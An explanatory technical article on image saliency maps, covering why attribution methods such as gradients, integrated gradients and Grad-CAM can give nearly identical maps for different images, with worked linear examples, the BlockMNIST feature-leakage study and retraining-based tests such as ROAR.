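# Identical saliency maps for different images: how attribution methods lose the difference, and how to test for it

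## What a saliency map claims, and when two maps should differ

A saliency map is an image that shows which parts of a picture a machine-learning model used to produce its output. It is usually a translucent layer of colour over the original picture, bright over the parts the model supposedly used and dark elsewhere. Developers use these maps to look for mistakes in image classifiers, the models that assign a picture to one of several classes. Other people use them to decide whether to believe a particular result, such as that a scan shows a tumour or that a photograph is a forgery. People want maps because a modern classifier is a neural network with millions of numerical weights, and they can learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

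Quite different images sometimes produce nearly identical saliency maps. This is often a defect, but not always. Two maps should differ only if the thing they are meant to show differs, so whether the similarity is a defect depends on what that thing is.

### From model to map

A saliency map is an image of the scores produced by an attribution method, a procedure that takes a model, an input and a target output and scores each part of the input for its importance. We can write the method as a function $A(f, x, c)$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the image and $c$ the target, such as the class "cat" or, for a model that writes text, one generated word. For a classifier, the number to explain is normally the logit $f_c(x)$, the model's raw score for class $c$ before conversion to a probability.

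There are dozens of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey them in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and argue that they all rely on assumptions, since each must define in advance what it means for a part of the input to be "absent" or "changed". A few families of methods cover most of what is used in practice.

The gradient, $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, measures how much the logit would change per unit change in pixel $i$, for very small changes. It takes little compute, but because it is local, a pixel can matter a lot to the output and still have a gradient near zero where the logit has levelled off.

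Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f_c / \partial x_i$. A pixel with value zero therefore scores zero regardless of how the model uses it, and the shapes in the picture are visible in the map.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the real image:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

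The scores sum exactly to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, but how that total is divided among the pixels depends on the baseline $x'$. Sarpong and Commey give a two-pixel example with the model $f = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The pixels score ½ each with the baseline $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 with the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both results are valid, so comparing two maps means little unless they use the same baseline.

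Grad-CAM works further inside the network, on the feature maps, which are a stack of coarse grids that a convolutional network computes from the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit over that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The software then stretches the result, a smooth blob, to the size of the photograph.

Modified backpropagation changes the rules of the backward pass that computes gradients. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each of the network's ReLU units (which pass on positive values and block negative ones). Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the logit among the units of each layer in turn, down to the pixels, keeping the total constant.

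Occlusion and other perturbation methods need no gradients. Occlusion covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the logit falls. RISE averages the outputs over many random masks, and LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for many altered copies. These methods run the model many times, on images with missing parts that may resemble nothing in the training data.

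Attention maps come from transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many vision models. At each layer, a transformer computes weights for how much each patch or word draws on every other. An attention map displays those weights, and a variant called attention rollout multiplies them through the layers. These maps take almost no extra computation, but Sarpong and Commey describe work in which quite different attention weights produced nearly identical predictions, so the weights alone don't establish what the output depended on. The formula for rollout also doesn't include the class $c$, so every class of a classifier gets the same map.

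### Object, label evidence and model evidence

When a classifier labels an X-ray of a broken wrist "fracture", a person could read the saliency map as showing where the wrist is, where the break is, or what the classifier used. These can be different places. The classifier may have learned to respond to a metal letter that the technicians at one hospital place beside the arm. A correct map would then highlight the letter, not the wrist or the break.

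Common evaluation practice encourages people to read a saliency map as a pointer to the object. In the pointing game, one of several localisation tests that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reviews, evaluators check whether the brightest point of the map falls on the annotated object. Tests like this yield a localisation score, which measures how well a map overlaps a region that people have marked. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses the pointing game for its own results but warns that the score does not, by itself, establish that the model relied on the marked region.

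An accurate model must have learned something about the label, but it may not use all the evidence for it, so a correct saliency map can leave some of that evidence out. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built artificial images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge were both relevant to the label, and trained a network on them until it reached 100% accuracy on the training set. The network used only the objects at the edge. A map of this network that left the centre dark would be correct, but it would score lower in any test that compared it with the designed evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights of their test networks by hand, so that they knew which pixels the networks used.

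The third possibility is that a map shows the model's evidence, meaning the parts or properties of the input that in fact change the model's output. An attribution method can report only this one of the three, since it has no access to the label's true causes or to what counts as an object. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov et al., 2026) accordingly treats a map as a causal claim that must hold up under intervention. If somebody removes the bright region, the output should change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns the same idea into a definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the observed effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind included in the model's training.

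*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) raises a serious objection to treating a saliency map as a claim about the model alone. It considers two features with $X_1 = Y - X_2$, where $Y$ is the label and $X_2$ is unrelated to it. The best model adds the two features and recovers $Y$ perfectly. Its gradient gives $X_2$ as much weight as $X_1$, although the model needs $X_2$ only to cancel a disturbance in $X_1$. In photographs, $X_2$ could be lighting. Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here, because changing $X_2$ in the world would also change $X_1$ and leave the output the same.

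They are right that a correct map doesn't justify any conclusion about the label, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a disease from a map of a diagnostic model. But to determine what the model used, we only need to specify the intervention. If we overwrite the value of $X_2$ in the input and leave $X_1$ alone, the output changes by exactly that amount, so in this sense $X_2$ is evidence. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe a similar choice for attribution methods based on Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff) and hold that the right choice depends on the application. For a model audit, the attributions should be true to the model.

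### Two kinds of collapse, and how to measure them

A map $A(f, x, c)$ collapses across images if it stays nearly the same when the model $f$ and target $c$ are fixed but the image $x$ is replaced by one with different evidence. It collapses across targets if, for a fixed model and image, it stays nearly the same whichever class or word is being explained. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) changed the model instead, replacing the trained weights of several networks with random ones, layer by layer. Guided backpropagation went on producing practically the same maps.

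"Nearly the same" needs a number. The usual candidates are cosine similarity, which treats each map as an arrow and measures the angle between the two; Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order in which the maps rank the parts; and SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures window by window in brightness, contrast and pattern. They can disagree badly. Suppose a method divides two photographs into five patches each, from left to right, and produces these scores:

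| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map P | 4 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Map Q | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

The cosine similarity is 85/102, or 0.83. SSIM, computed with a single window over the whole strip and without the small constants that stabilise the formula, is 0.67. The rank correlation is exactly 0. A person would probably judge the maps similar, as the cosine does, since both have a bright centre and not much else. But P is brighter at the left end than at the right, and Q is the reverse. If the evidence lies at the ends, that faint difference is the only informative thing in either map. Rank correlation detects it, but also gives the order of thousands of almost-black background pixels as much weight as the order of the few bright ones.

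Dropping the signs of a map's values can also hide differences. The maps (3, 1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, −3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but this becomes 1 if absolute values are taken first, as much plotting software does. Adebayo and colleagues saw this effect with integrated gradients. After they randomised the top layers of the network, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when they kept the signs but stayed high when they dropped them, and the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. Dropping signs can also contribute to collapse across targets. The same ear may raise the score for one breed of dog and lower it for another, and a map without signs will mark it equally for both.

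Even two standard correlation measures can give different results on the same real maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeated the randomisation experiment on an image transformer and found that rank correlation dropped more steeply than Pearson correlation when the final layer's weights were randomised. Saying that two maps are "90% similar" is therefore almost useless without stating which measure was used and how signs were handled.

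### When sameness is a fault

A master's thesis supplies the vocabulary for what should happen instead. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, proposed three axioms for explanation methods. With $d$ for a distance, $x_a$ and $x_b$ for two inputs and $e_a$ and $e_b$ for their explanations, they are:

- Identity: identical inputs must have identical explanations. If $d(x_a, x_b) = 0$, then $d(e_a, e_b) = 0$.
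- Separability: different inputs must not have identical explanations. If $d(x_a, x_b) \neq 0$, then $d(e_a, e_b) > 0$.
- Stability: similar inputs must have similar explanations. For models that predict a number, Honegger requires a positive rank correlation between the distances among the inputs (with their predictions) and the distances among the explanations. For classifiers, inputs with the same predicted class should have explanations that fall into the same cluster.

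Honegger worked with tables of house prices and machine failures, but the formulas require only a distance, so they can also be applied to images. Under separability, if a model values two different houses at 400,000 each, their explanations must still differ, because the model arrived at that price differently for each house.

Honegger saw that requiring different inputs to have different explanations assumes the model has no more degrees of freedom than its prediction function requires. The thesis gives the example of a fraud detector that receives the details of each credit-card transaction and the weather at the time. Two transactions are identical except that one took place in rain and the other in sunshine. The weather has no effect on the prediction, so both get the same explanation, which Honegger says is the correct behaviour. The formal notation includes the assumption, since it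 defines each input as a vector of *relevant* features.

An image classifier breaks the assumption almost by design. Good training makes it indifferent to most of what varies between photographs: the wallpaper, the weather, a shift of a few pixels. Two photographs can differ in nearly every pixel and not differ at all in what moves the logit. If so, identical maps are right, and a method that produced different ones would be inventing a distinction. What the axiom should demand of a saliency map is that the maps differ when the model's evidence differs in place or in weight. Sameness is a fault only then. (A map holds one score per location, so it can't show that the model responded to the colour of a patch in one photograph and to its texture in another. Two identical maps may both be accurate there and still leave the difference out.)

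The axiom is also too weak as a requirement on images. Any distance above zero satisfies it, so two maps that differ only in the fifth decimal place pass. Honegger suggests treating the axioms as soft criteria, measured by the percentage of cases that comply, and checking a sample of explanations for duplicates. That works for a table with sixteen columns, but maps with thousands of scores hardly ever coincide exactly, so collapse has to mean *nearly* the same map, by a stated measure.

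"Separability" has more than one meaning in this literature. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, use it as Honegger does, though they group it with "consistency" and found it listed in only one of the surveys they reviewed. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses it for the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant features within a single explanation.

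A drawing of an image's edges satisfies separability without involving any model, because different photographs have different outlines and the same photograph always has the same one. An edge drawing is an example of a trivial control, a map made without consulting the model. Kuturin and colleagues use three: random noise, a blob in the middle of the frame and the edges of the image. Another is the average of all the regions that annotators have marked in a dataset. The blob, or centre prior, marks the same spot in every picture and so collapses completely, but it can still earn a respectable localisation score because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Adebayo and colleagues found the output of an edge detector strikingly similar to that of guided backpropagation. Kuturin and colleagues therefore adopt a rule from earlier work on saliency benchmarks, that an attribution method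 should be compared with the best trivial control available, not merely with noise. If a method can't beat a blob, its score gives no reason to think that its maps depend on the model in any useful way, though beating the blob is only one test.

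## A linear classifier gives every image the same gradient

A model can produce identical maps for different images even when it works correctly. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its score is $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The gradient of that score is $w$ for every image, so correctly computed gradient maps are all identical.

Suppose a linear classifier for three-pixel images has the weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$. In image A only the first pixel is lit, and in image B only the third.

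| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 0.5) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

A and B both score 2, but A's score comes from its first pixel (2 × 1) and B's from its third (0.5 × 4). The gradient map shows how the score would change if each pixel changed. In either image, raising the first pixel by one unit adds 2, and raising the second, which is black in both, subtracts 1. Gradient times input gives each pixel's contribution to the score, so it highlights only the first pixel in A and only the third in B.

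The gradient map is correct, but it doesn't help an auditor explain why B scored 2. It ranks the first pixel highest, although that pixel is already zero in B. A deletion test, which removes the parts a map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls, shows the problem. Removing the first pixel changes nothing, while removing the third pixel, which the product ranks highest, lowers the score from 2 to 0.

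*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same difference with money. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000, of which 105,000 came from the first, so the investment with the smaller gradient contributed more. Ancona and colleagues also prove that on a linear model gradient times input agrees with integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and one-pixel occlusion if they all use a baseline of zero, so any of these methods would have distinguished A from B.

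They call the gradient a "local" attribution and the product a "global" one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the two words the other way round, so it is safer to avoid both.

The product of gradient and input also loses information. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) considers a linear model whose output is 2 at the input (1, −1). Each coordinate contributes +1, one as 1 × 1 and the other as (−1) × (−1), so the scores don't show that the inputs had opposite signs. The product still satisfies the corrected version of separability, at least for a linear model, because two images get different product maps exactly when they differ in a pixel with a nonzero weight.

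### Regions that share a gradient

A ReLU network acts as a linear classifier within each region of images. A region is a set of images for which the same units pass their inputs on and the rest block theirs. Within region $i$, the network only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so its output is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. The constant $b_i$ combines the effects of the biases, the fixed numbers that units add to their inputs. Armenta (2026) notes in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that this description holds at almost every input. All images in one region share the gradient $w_i$, for the same reason that A and B share a gradient.

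Real photographs probably don't often share a region. Armenta cites earlier experiments in which gradient-based maps changed substantially under perturbations that barely changed the output. That work traced the changes to the walls between regions. If a tiny perturbation can cross a wall, two unrelated photographs are unlikely to be in the same region.

Nearly identical gradient maps are easier to find than identical ones. In a regression example, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that the gradient gave three features with linear effects a relevance close to one, whatever their values. Ancona and colleagues found that a very shallow classifier of film reviews behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing independently of its context. Gradient maps can look alike for other reasons. In the BlockMNIST experiments, a digit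 occupies one of two positions, and the gradient marks both.

### Weak dependence and completeness

One might hope for a map that has the virtues of both the gradient and the product. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that there are limits to this. They define two properties of a saliency map $S(x)$ for a piecewise-linear model:

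- Weak dependence on inputs: within a region, $S(x)$ is the same for every $x$ and depends only on that region's $w_i$ and $b_i$.
- Completeness: there is a function $\phi$ such that $\phi(S(x), x) = f(x)$ for every model and input. Anyone who has the map and the image can then work out the output. (A second version uses the maps of the image and a baseline to recover the difference between their outputs.)

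Weak dependence requires all images in the same region to get the same map. Completeness here means that the output can be computed from the map and the image together, which is looser than the usual requirement that the scores add up to the output or to its difference from a baseline. The gradient map of our linear classifier is weakly dependent, and it is also complete because multiplying (2, −1, 0.5) by the pixels and adding up the results gives the score. A map can therefore be complete in this sense and still be identical for A and B, but people looking at a coloured overlay don't do that multiplication by eye.

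The trouble starts with the biases. Proposition 4 of the paper states that for piecewise-linear functions no saliency map satisfies both properties in general. The proof counts numbers:

1. Consider models that share the same regions, and pick one region. If the image has $D$ pixels, a model's behaviour in that region depends on $D$ weights and one bias, so $D + 1$ numbers.
2. By weak dependence, the map in that region depends on those $D + 1$ numbers and nothing else. But the map itself contains only $D$ numbers.
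3. Two different settings, $(w, b)$ and $(w', b')$, must therefore produce the same map $S$.
4. By completeness, $\phi(S, x)$ must equal both $w \cdot x + b$ and $w' \cdot x + b'$ for every $x$ in the region.
5. Two linear formulas can agree throughout a region only if $w = w'$ and $b = b'$, which contradicts step 3.

For a one-pixel image $x$, the models $2x$ and $2x + 5$ both have the gradient map 2. At $x = 1$ their outputs are 2 and 7, so the gradient map and the pixel value together don't determine the output.

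Step 3 of the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the map varies continuously with the weights and the bias. Without it, a method could pack a weight and the bias into one score by interleaving their decimal digits. No one would want to read such a map, so the gap matters little in practice. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the conflict in the baseline version disappears if the network has no biases, or if the image and the baseline lie on the same linear piece.

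In practice, then, the designer of a method has to choose. The gradient and guided backpropagation have weak dependence. Integrated gradients is complete, so its map can vary within a region. Srinivas and Fleuret demonstrate this with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these scores:

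| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

They call this counter-intuitive because the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ at all three inputs, but that criticism is only partly fair. Two thirds of the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where $x_2$ matters more, and the scores correctly add up the sensitivity along the whole line. The scores would be wrong only if they were read as the sensitivity at the input itself.

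### Adding the biases

Since the proof turns on one missing number, Srinivas and Fleuret respond by supplying more numbers. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the image doubles the output, and it follows that the output equals the gradient times the input, summed over the pixels. They extend this to networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1:

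$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

The "full gradient" consists of the input gradient and a separate term for each bias. For example, at $x = 2$, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ outputs 1, but its gradient is zero because the ReLU is off, so neither the gradient nor gradient times input accounts for any of the output. The full gradient assigns 1 to the bias outside the ReLU and 0 to the bias inside it.

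This representation is complete, but it is constant within each region, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. Our linear classifier has no biases, so its full gradient is again (2, −1, 0.5).

The picture that people look at is different. To draw it, Srinivas and Fleuret multiply the input gradient by the image, take absolute values, rescale, and add up the bias terms from all the convolutional layers. They admit that the resulting map, FullGrad, can't have both properties, and neither can other saliency maps. When they blackened the pixels that each map ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, the output of a VGG-16 classifier changed less with FullGrad than with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or the plain gradient. This is evidence that FullGrad finds unimportant pixels, but the test doesn't measure how different the maps of two photographs are.

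### A shift that should change nothing

The opposite fault is a map that changes when the model's evidence hasn't. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) produced it in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* by adding a constant to every input and adjusting the first layer's biases to cancel it, which leaves the weights, outputs and gradients unchanged. They argue that the maps should stay the same too, and call this requirement input invariance.

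The linear classifier shows what can go wrong. Add a constant $k$ to every pixel of A and B, and subtract $1.5k$ from the score to compensate. Both images still score 2, but gradient times input gives:

| Constant added | Image A | Image B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| 1 | (4, −1, 0.5) | (2, −1, 2.5) | 0.74 |
| 10 | (22, −10, 5) | (20, −10, 7) | 0.99 |

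The larger the constant, the closer both maps come to a multiple of the gradient. So the method that told the two images apart also stops doing so, just because the pixels are stored in a different range.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and took pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network, identical except for the first layer's biases, took the same images with values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

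The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, as did PatternNet, which estimates from the data what input patterns excite each unit. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, but not when it was a vector of zeros. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation gave different maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave identical maps when the method it was applied to did, and different maps otherwise.

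More methods failed when the constant varied from pixel to pixel. With a checkerboard, integrated gradients failed with the black baseline as well. Kindermans and colleagues then calculated the constant that would make gradient times input produce an image of a cat, and limited it to ±0.3 so that the digit remained visible. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and both versions of integrated gradients all showed a cat as the explanation of a digit. Among the methods that divide the output between the pixels, only PatternAttribution did not fail. It takes its reference point from the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when a constant is added.

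Some of these cases are arguably not failures, because changing the encoding can change the question being asked. MNIST digits are white on black, so a vector of zeros is an all-black image in the first encoding and an all-white image in the second. Comparing a digit with a black image is a different question from comparing it with a white one, and the answers should differ. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the explanation of a prediction about an older man changes depending on whether the baseline is the general population or other older men, and both comparisons are reasonable. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, likewise conclude that families of methods answer distinct questions and do not approximate one true explanation.

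The objection seems right for integrated gradients. The mistake is to shift the images but not the baseline. If we add the same constant to both, the map stays the same under any shift, including the checkerboard and the cat, because neither the difference between image and baseline nor the output at any point on the line between them changes.

That argument is less convincing for gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation. Higgs and colleagues class these as methods with an implicit baseline, which the user doesn't choose. A developer who changes how a program normalises its images therefore also changes the question, quite possibly without knowing it. Kindermans and colleagues note that suitable normalisation would fix many of their own examples, but not every possible transformation. A failed invariance test is thus at least a reason to look for an undeclared baseline.

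### One map per class, on purpose

A saliency map that doesn't depend on the image may describe the model well, even though it explains individual images poorly. The weights (2, −1, 0.5) describe everything our linear classifier does. In *Rethinking interpretation*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) argue that an explanation valid for a single input is too restrictive for interpreting a model. To describe deep networks in a similar way, they propose "input-agnostic" saliency maps, which are made for a class without reference to any particular image.

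The method starts from a black picture. It subtracts the picture from a batch of 128 sample images, calculates the direction that would, on average, push those images towards the chosen class, and updates the picture accordingly. A cap on the picture's overall magnitude keeps a few pixels from dominating. After 650 steps, a second procedure uses the network's activations to suppress noise, and the cycle runs twice. One picture takes about 19 minutes for VGG-16.

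Akhtar and Jalwana made such pictures for ten ImageNet classes and checked whether classifiers recognised the intended class in them. The pictures scored 0.99 out of 1 with the network that produced them and between 0.69 and 0.94 with other networks. This suggests that the pictures capture something general about the classes, although choosing among ten classes is much easier than among ImageNet's thousand.

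They also criticise maps of single images, arguing that a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne could get very similar maps if their silhouettes match, even though the network treats them differently. This is a thought experiment, and they don't measure how often it happens. They also call this problem "weak dependence", here meaning that the map depends too little on the model. They present their own maps as a complement to the usual kind.

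The best argument for input-agnostic maps is that they can help when nobody has the right image to explain. Akhtar and Jalwana trained three VGG-16 networks with backdoors, which behaved normally until a trigger pattern appeared in the image. One labelled any picture containing a Nike sign "castle". An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered picture to make an ordinary saliency map from, but the input-agnostic maps for "castle" contained recognisable traces of the sign. Akhtar and Jalwana tested only visible triggers, and some modern backdoors use triggers that people can't see.

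## Digits in two positions: gradients that mark both

A linear classifier must have the same gradient for every image. A deep network's gradients can vary between images, so if they mark the same places in different images, the reason must lie in what the network learned. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) studied this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* using BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they chose where to put the evidence for the label.

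Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and this digit determines the class. The other, the null block, holds a square patch of straight and slanted lines that is the same for both classes. The order of the blocks is random. The design imitates ordinary photographs, in which the object can be anywhere in the frame and the background contains edges much like the object's.

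Shah and colleagues trained two networks on these images. One was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and the other was an MLP, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Blackening the whole null block almost never changed the predicted class, so the digit alone seems to decide it.

The gradients nevertheless marked both blocks, wherever the digit was. When the same digit was at the top of one image and the bottom of another, the maps for both images were bright in the same two regions.

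Adversarial training, a way of making networks robust, produced quite different maps. For each training image, a search finds the small change to the pixels that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. The gradients of a ResNet18 and an MLP trained this way marked the digit and left the null block dark.

For the standard networks, the maps of different images are alike, at least in which blocks they mark. Shah and colleagues measured the share of the highest-ranked pixels that fell in the null block, averaged over the test images, and found that it was much larger for the standard networks than for the adversarially trained ones. They didn't calculate how similar the maps of two images were, so the maps may still have differed in detail.

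### Ruling out other explanations

Shah and colleagues tested whether the gradient simply responds to any sharp line by training standard networks on BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block and the same patch of lines is always below it. The gradients marked only the digit, so the lines alone do not explain the bright null block, and the digit's position must also vary across the dataset.

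Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places where other images in the dataset carry the signal. If the digit is at the bottom, the map also marks the top block because the digit was there in half of the training images.

The networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top were 100% accurate when the digit was at the top, but scored only about 55% when it moved to the bottom, where guessing would score 50%. They had learned the position along with the digit, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. This is probably because the digit is always close to an edge of the image, where the filters behave differently.

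The result was the same for 2 against 4, for 3 against 7 and for all ten digits. The maps also weren't left over from the random weights from which training starts. On four other image datasets, gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, and the values before and after were uncorrelated.

Changing the attribution method didn't help either. Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked the null block for the standard networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 sometimes marked only the null block. It still marked the null block with BlockMNIST-Top and with adversarial training, where the other four methods marked only the digit.

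The occlusion maps complicate the claim that the evidence is known here. If they are bright over the null block, covering the lines there changed the logit. The predicted class can still stay the same, because the logit can fall without the other class overtaking it. BlockMNIST therefore fixes which block is evidence for the label, but the model's output may still have depended slightly on the null block. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their networks' weights by hand.

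### Feature leakage in ten numbers

To prove that leakage can follow from ordinary training, Shah and colleagues simplified the dataset. An input now consists of $d$ blocks:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \eta g_2,\ \ldots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \ldots,\ \eta g_d]$$

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $u^*$ is a fixed pattern of length 1, each $g_i$ is random noise, and $\eta$ is its strength. The position $j$ of the signal is random but always in the first half of the blocks, so the second half contains no signal.

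Theorem 1 concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units, and requires $\eta < 1/(10d)$. It states that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same nonzero size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half, for every input. (A max-margin classifier is one that, for a fixed overall size of its weights, gets its least certain training example right by as much as possible.) The argument runs as follows:

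1. With infinitely many units, a probability distribution over units describes the network. Earlier work by Chizat and Bach showed that if gradient descent on this distribution converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier.
2. Shah and colleagues propose a classifier with just two kinds of unit. One looks for $u^*$ in all the blocks of the first half and adds up what it finds. The other does the same with the opposite sign. Both have the same positive bias.
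3. They prove that this classifier has the maximum margin. If a unit gave unequal weights to the blocks, replacing the largest and the smallest by their average would shrink the weight vector without reducing the average score on the hardest examples. Equal weights are therefore best.
4. Both kinds of unit have the same weights apart from the sign, so the gradient at any input is a multiple of those weights: equal in the first half and zero in the second.

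The smallest version has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. If $s$ is the sum of the first five numbers, the classifier in the proof is, up to a positive factor,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 + s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s)$$

Two inputs with the signal in different places then give:

| | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers 1 to 5 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, −1) |
| Numbers 6 to 10 | all 0 | all 0 |
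| Score | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient for numbers 1 to 5, up to scale | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Gradient for numbers 6 to 10 | all 0 | all 0 |

Setting the second number of C to zero lowers the score from 2 to 0, and setting any other number to zero leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient marks all five numbers. Between $s = -1$ and $s = 1$ the formula reduces to $2s$, so the network has become a linear classifier on these data, although its units would have allowed a nonlinear one.

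Gradient times input would distinguish C from D, because the other numbers are zero. This doesn't work on BlockMNIST, because the null block is not empty. Integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, marked both blocks there.

Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number data. The standard network's gradient gave equal weight to the five positions, as the theorem predicts. Another network was adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number, and its gradient marked only the signal's position. Both networks classified every test example correctly.

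An attacker who lowers each of the first five numbers of C by 0.35 reduces their sum from 1 to −0.75, so the summing classifier gets the label wrong. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training instead leads to a classifier with two units for each position, one that responds only when the number is above 1/3 and one that responds only when it is below −1/3. This classifier would still get the label right after the same attack, which changes the second number to 0.65 and the other four to −0.35. Its response to the second number would be proportional to 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95, while the other four together would contribute only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 in the opposite direction. Only one unit would respond to the original C, so the gradient there would be nonzero in only one position.

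They prove this last point about the gradient, but not that adversarial training produces the classifier. There is some evidence that it does. In networks with 50,000 hidden units, the first-layer units that responded to a single position had large output weights, and most biases were negative, as thresholds require.

The theorem has other limits. It shows that one max-margin classifier leaks, but others might not, and it assumes that training converges. It doesn't cover convolutional networks or networks with more than one hidden layer. The second half of each input contains only faint, shapeless noise, so nothing in it corresponds to the lines of the null patch.

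Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, reached a similar result while studying why networks are easy to attack. They proved that gradient descent drives each hidden unit's weights towards an average of the data's cluster centres, even when the network could use each feature separately. They also found this averaging in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Their results make it more plausible that the summing classifier isn't just an artefact of infinite width, though they didn't study saliency maps.

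### Retraining on the top and the bottom pixels

In real photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels are evidence. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test for this situation called ROAR (remove and retrain). It removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in each training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far the accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy might fall because the network had never seen images with holes, rather than because evidence was missing. By this test, several attribution methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than a random ranking.

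Shah and colleagues turned ROAR into a comparison between the two ends of a ranking, which they call DiffROAR:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(A, k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M(A_k^{\text{top}}) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M(A_k^{\text{bot}})$$

Here $A$ is the attribution method, $M$ the network architecture and $k$ the percentage of pixels kept. $\mathrm{PredPower}$ is the best accuracy that a network of type $M$ can reach using only the selected pixels. In practice, Shah and colleagues trained a network, ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient, and made two copies of the dataset, one keeping only the top $k$ per cent of pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent. They trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the bottom-pixel accuracy from the top-pixel accuracy. If the networks reach 70% on the top pixels and 50% on the bottom ones, DiffROAR is 20 points. A random ranking scores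 zero on average, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful for predicting the label.

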